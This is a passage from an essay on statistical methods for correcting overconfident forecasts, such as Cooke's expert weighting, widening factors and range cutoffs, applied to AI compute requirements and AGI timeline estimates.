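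Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against the method. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two should get equal weight, and the chance of tails in their mixture is correctly 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the expert who expects heads gets four times the other's weight. The mixture's chance of tails then falls to 32% when the analyst uses it to predict the removed tail. Removing a head causes the opposite error. The objection is sound, though the example exaggerates the problem by using two experts who are wrong in opposite directions.

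Later tests held back larger groups of questions. Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of each study's questions and scored the forecasts on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Cooke's weights gave the better forecasts in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, and the weights gave the better forecasts in 42.

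Cooke's weights won by producing narrower ranges. Average statistical accuracy on the new questions was 0.43 with Cooke's weights and 0.54 with equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Someone who wants informative forecasts may accept the small loss of accuracy. But in these studies, equal weights already correct ranges that are too narrow, and Cooke's weights slightly undo that correction. Cooke also co-wrote both of the most favourable tests, so an independent test would be useful.

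The differences between experts seem to be real. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the experts in each study 1,000 times. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. However, the weights can be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one split of the questions. For seven of them, the weight ranged from zero to all of it, depending on which questions the analysts held back.

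Suitable test questions are hard to find for AI timelines. Forecasters can be tested on benchmark scores and company revenues, but good short-range forecasts of these are little evidence that someone's range for AGI is wide enough.

### Multiplying a finished range

Readers usually can't question the forecaster, but they can widen the range themselves. The simplest way is to multiply its width by a factor and keep the middle where it is. Shlyakhter recommended basing such factors on the record of past errors. For 90% ranges, his formula for the tails gives a factor of about 1.8 if the forecaster is as overconfident as physicists, and about 3.8 if as overconfident as the population and energy agencies.

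Suppose a hypothetical forecast gives a 90% range of 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP for the compute that advanced AI needs. The middle is 10^29, and each end is three orders of magnitude away. Widening the range by a factor of 1.8 on a log scale puts each end 5.4 orders of magnitude from the middle, for a range of 10^23.6 to 10^34.4. Widening it by a factor of 3.8 puts each end 11.4 orders of magnitude away, for a range of 10^17.6 to 10^40.4.

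The low ends are implausible because if so little computation were enough, somebody would almost certainly have built advanced AI by accident. Epoch AI's central projection for the largest training run of 2025 was close to 10^26 FLOP, whereas a human brain performs 10^17.6 FLOP in about seven minutes at Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second.

### Cutting the range to fit what is known

*Factoring out bias and overconfidence*, an undated draft paper by Siegrist, Ferson and Finkel, deals with a similar problem in medicine. Doctors make large, lopsided errors when they predict how long terminally ill patients will live. Siegrist and colleagues propose widening each prediction by the whole distribution of past errors instead of a single factor. Taken literally, their method allows for errors of any size, so they suggest ruling out any error longer than the maximum human lifespan, which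 one estimate puts at 126 years.

The AI forecaster can likewise rule out compute requirements that past training runs have met. The usual rule is then to scale up the probabilities of all higher requirements by the same factor, so that they sum to one. The table shows the result for a cutoff of 10^26 FLOP, assuming that each distribution is lognormal.

| Widening factor | 90% range before the cut | Probability below the cut | 90% range after the cut | Median after the cut |
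|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 to 10^32 | 5% | 10^26.6 to 10^32.0 | 10^29.1 |
| 1.8 | 10^23.6 to 10^34.4 | 18% | 10^26.5 to 10^34.7 | 10^29.7 |
| 3.8 | 10^17.6 to 10^40.4 | 33% | 10^26.6 to 10^41.7 | 10^32.0 |

The larger factor raises the median a thousandfold, though the correction was supposed to change only the width. This is hard to justify. The forecaster presumably knew about existing training runs and chose 10^26 as the low end partly for that reason. Because the low end is based on fact rather than judgement, it doesn't need the same correction as the high end. Widening only the upper side keeps the median at 10^29 and gives a high end of 10^34.4 or 10^40.4, depending on the factor.

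How firmly to cut the low end of a range depends on what the range describes. A training run of 10^26 FLOP that did not produce advanced AI shows that the methods of the time were not enough with that much compute, but better algorithms might later succeed with less. A firm cut is therefore reasonable if the range describes the compute needed with today's algorithms. If it describes the compute needed with whatever methods exist when AGI arrives, lower values remain possible. Cotra took a middle course by partially cutting the lifetime and short-horizon anchors.

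Correcting a range of dates also requires choosing a scale. Suppose a forecaster's 90% range for the arrival of AGI is 2 to 25 years from now.

| Widening factor | Widened on a logarithmic scale | Widened on an ordinary scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 25 years | 2 to 25 years |
| 1.8 | 9 months to 69 years | 7 years ago to 34 years from now |
| 3.8 | 3 weeks to about 860 years | 30 years ago to 57 years from now |

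Widening the range on a logarithmic scale avoids dates in the past, but the choice of scale matters as much as the choice of factor. With the smaller factor, the late end of the range is 34 years on a linear scale and 69 years on a logarithmic one.

No known fact rules out AGI arriving in nine months as clearly as past training runs rule out 10^23.6 FLOP. Three weeks is harder to believe, because a developer would need to have the system almost ready. If the wait is lognormal, the factor of 3.8 gives a 25% chance of AGI within a year and an 18% chance that it takes more than a century. The forecaster's original 90% range now holds only 33% of the probability. Few people who had studied the subject would accept this distribution as a summary of what they know. The agencies that needed such a large factor had often published very narrow ranges, and a multiplier estimated from those doesn't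 apply well to a range whose high end is already more than 12 times its low end.

### Adjusting a model's output by judgement

AI forecasters who build models usually correct the results by hand. When Halstead, Lifland and Kokotajlo updated their timelines in August 2026, each ran the same model with their own inputs and then changed the result.

Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. If the time until automated coding is lognormally distributed, this change widens the range by a factor of about 1.3 on a logarithmic scale and moves the median about six months later. Either of Shlyakhter's factors would widen the range much more.

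Another way to understand the change is as a mixture. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is fundamentally wrong, and that in this case automated coding has only a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035. The combined probabilities are then:

by 2030: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

by 2035: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

Halstead did not calculate the figures this way. But writing an adjustment as a mixture has an advantage over simply changing the numbers, because the forecaster has to say how likely the model is to be wrong and what would happen if it were. Readers can then disagree with either part.

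Lifland moved the forecast later to allow for unknown limitations and mistakes, as he had done with the AI 2027 model. He thought that adjustment had improved the AI 2027 forecast, but he made a smaller one this time because the new model had been tested more. Kokotajlo moved his forecast about a month earlier and gave it slightly less uncertainty.

Some of Halstead's other adjustments narrowed the range. For the period between automated coding and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, Halstead set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, in case research has bottlenecks missing from the model. Halstead also set a maximum of two, five or ten years in about three-quarters of the simulations, because the model leaves out AI's ability to speed up chip design and production. Each change corrects a specific omission, so readers can check it in a way they can't check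 a general allowance for "unknown unknowns".

A general allowance for unknown errors depends on guessing their direction. Halstead and Lifland both guessed that such errors would make automated coding arrive later than forecast, but the error that METR's report pointed to in November would make it arrive earlier.

### When widening makes a forecast worse

A correction can easily make a range too wide. The next table shows the effect on the average interval score, assuming normal errors. A score of 1 is the best possible for a forecaster with a given amount of knowledge, and higher scores are worse.

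| Widening the range really needs | No widening | Widened by 1.8 | Widened by 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Multiplying a range by 3.8 when it needs a factor of only 1.8 gives a worse score than leaving it alone. If the range was already calibrated, multiplying by 3.8 triples the score (lower is better). Multiplying by 1.8 is less risky because the score is never more than about 60% above the best in any of these cases, although it still worsens the score of a range that was already calibrated.

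Whether a forecast needs correcting depends partly on whether someone has already corrected it. Friedman advises officials to treat their own 90% judgements as closer to 60%, and to apply the same correction to advice from other people. If an adviser has read the same article and already made the correction, the official will discount the advice a second time. For ranges, widening by a factor of 1.8 twice on a log scale widens the range by 3.24 in total, which turns 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP into 10^19.3 to 10^38.7.

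Forecasters may also change what they report in response to being corrected. Siegrist and colleagues warn that if decision-makers discount what experts tell them, experts have a reason to exaggerate more, which leads to further discounting. They compare this to engineers delaying the green light because some drivers run the red, which leads drivers who notice the delay to run it later still. Their remedy is to check forecasts against outcomes, which is not yet possible for AI timelines. Until then, forecasters can help by publishing both the model's range and their adjusted one, as the AI Futures Project does, so readers can see how much the forecasters have already corrected.

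Wide ranges can also hide what a forecaster knows. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* gives the example of a dinner guest who, to be 90% sure of being right, promises to arrive "between 5 and 8" instead of at about 5:30. A reader replied that nobody expects this in daily life, and that people need to give a wider range only when someone specifically asks for 90%. The reply seems right, and forecasters can state more than one range. A forecaster who thinks AGI will most likely arrive in the early 2030s can say so with a 50% range and still give a 90% range that extends for decades. The nuclear physics data suggest that the 50% range may also need less widening than the 90% range.

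For AI forecasts, the most serious problem with a widening factor is that nearly all of the extra width can end up on the late side. After the cut at 10^26 FLOP, the low end of the 90% range was almost the same with every factor, while the high end rose by nearly ten orders of magnitude. The chance that advanced AI needs less than ten times the compute at the cut was 9% without widening, 11% with a factor of 1.8 and 8% with a factor of 3.8. A forecaster who is too sure that AGI won't come soon can therefore remain just as sure after widening the range by almost any factor. Correcting that mistake requires assessing the early end separately, by considering what would have to be true for current methods to be nearly sufficient and how likely that is.
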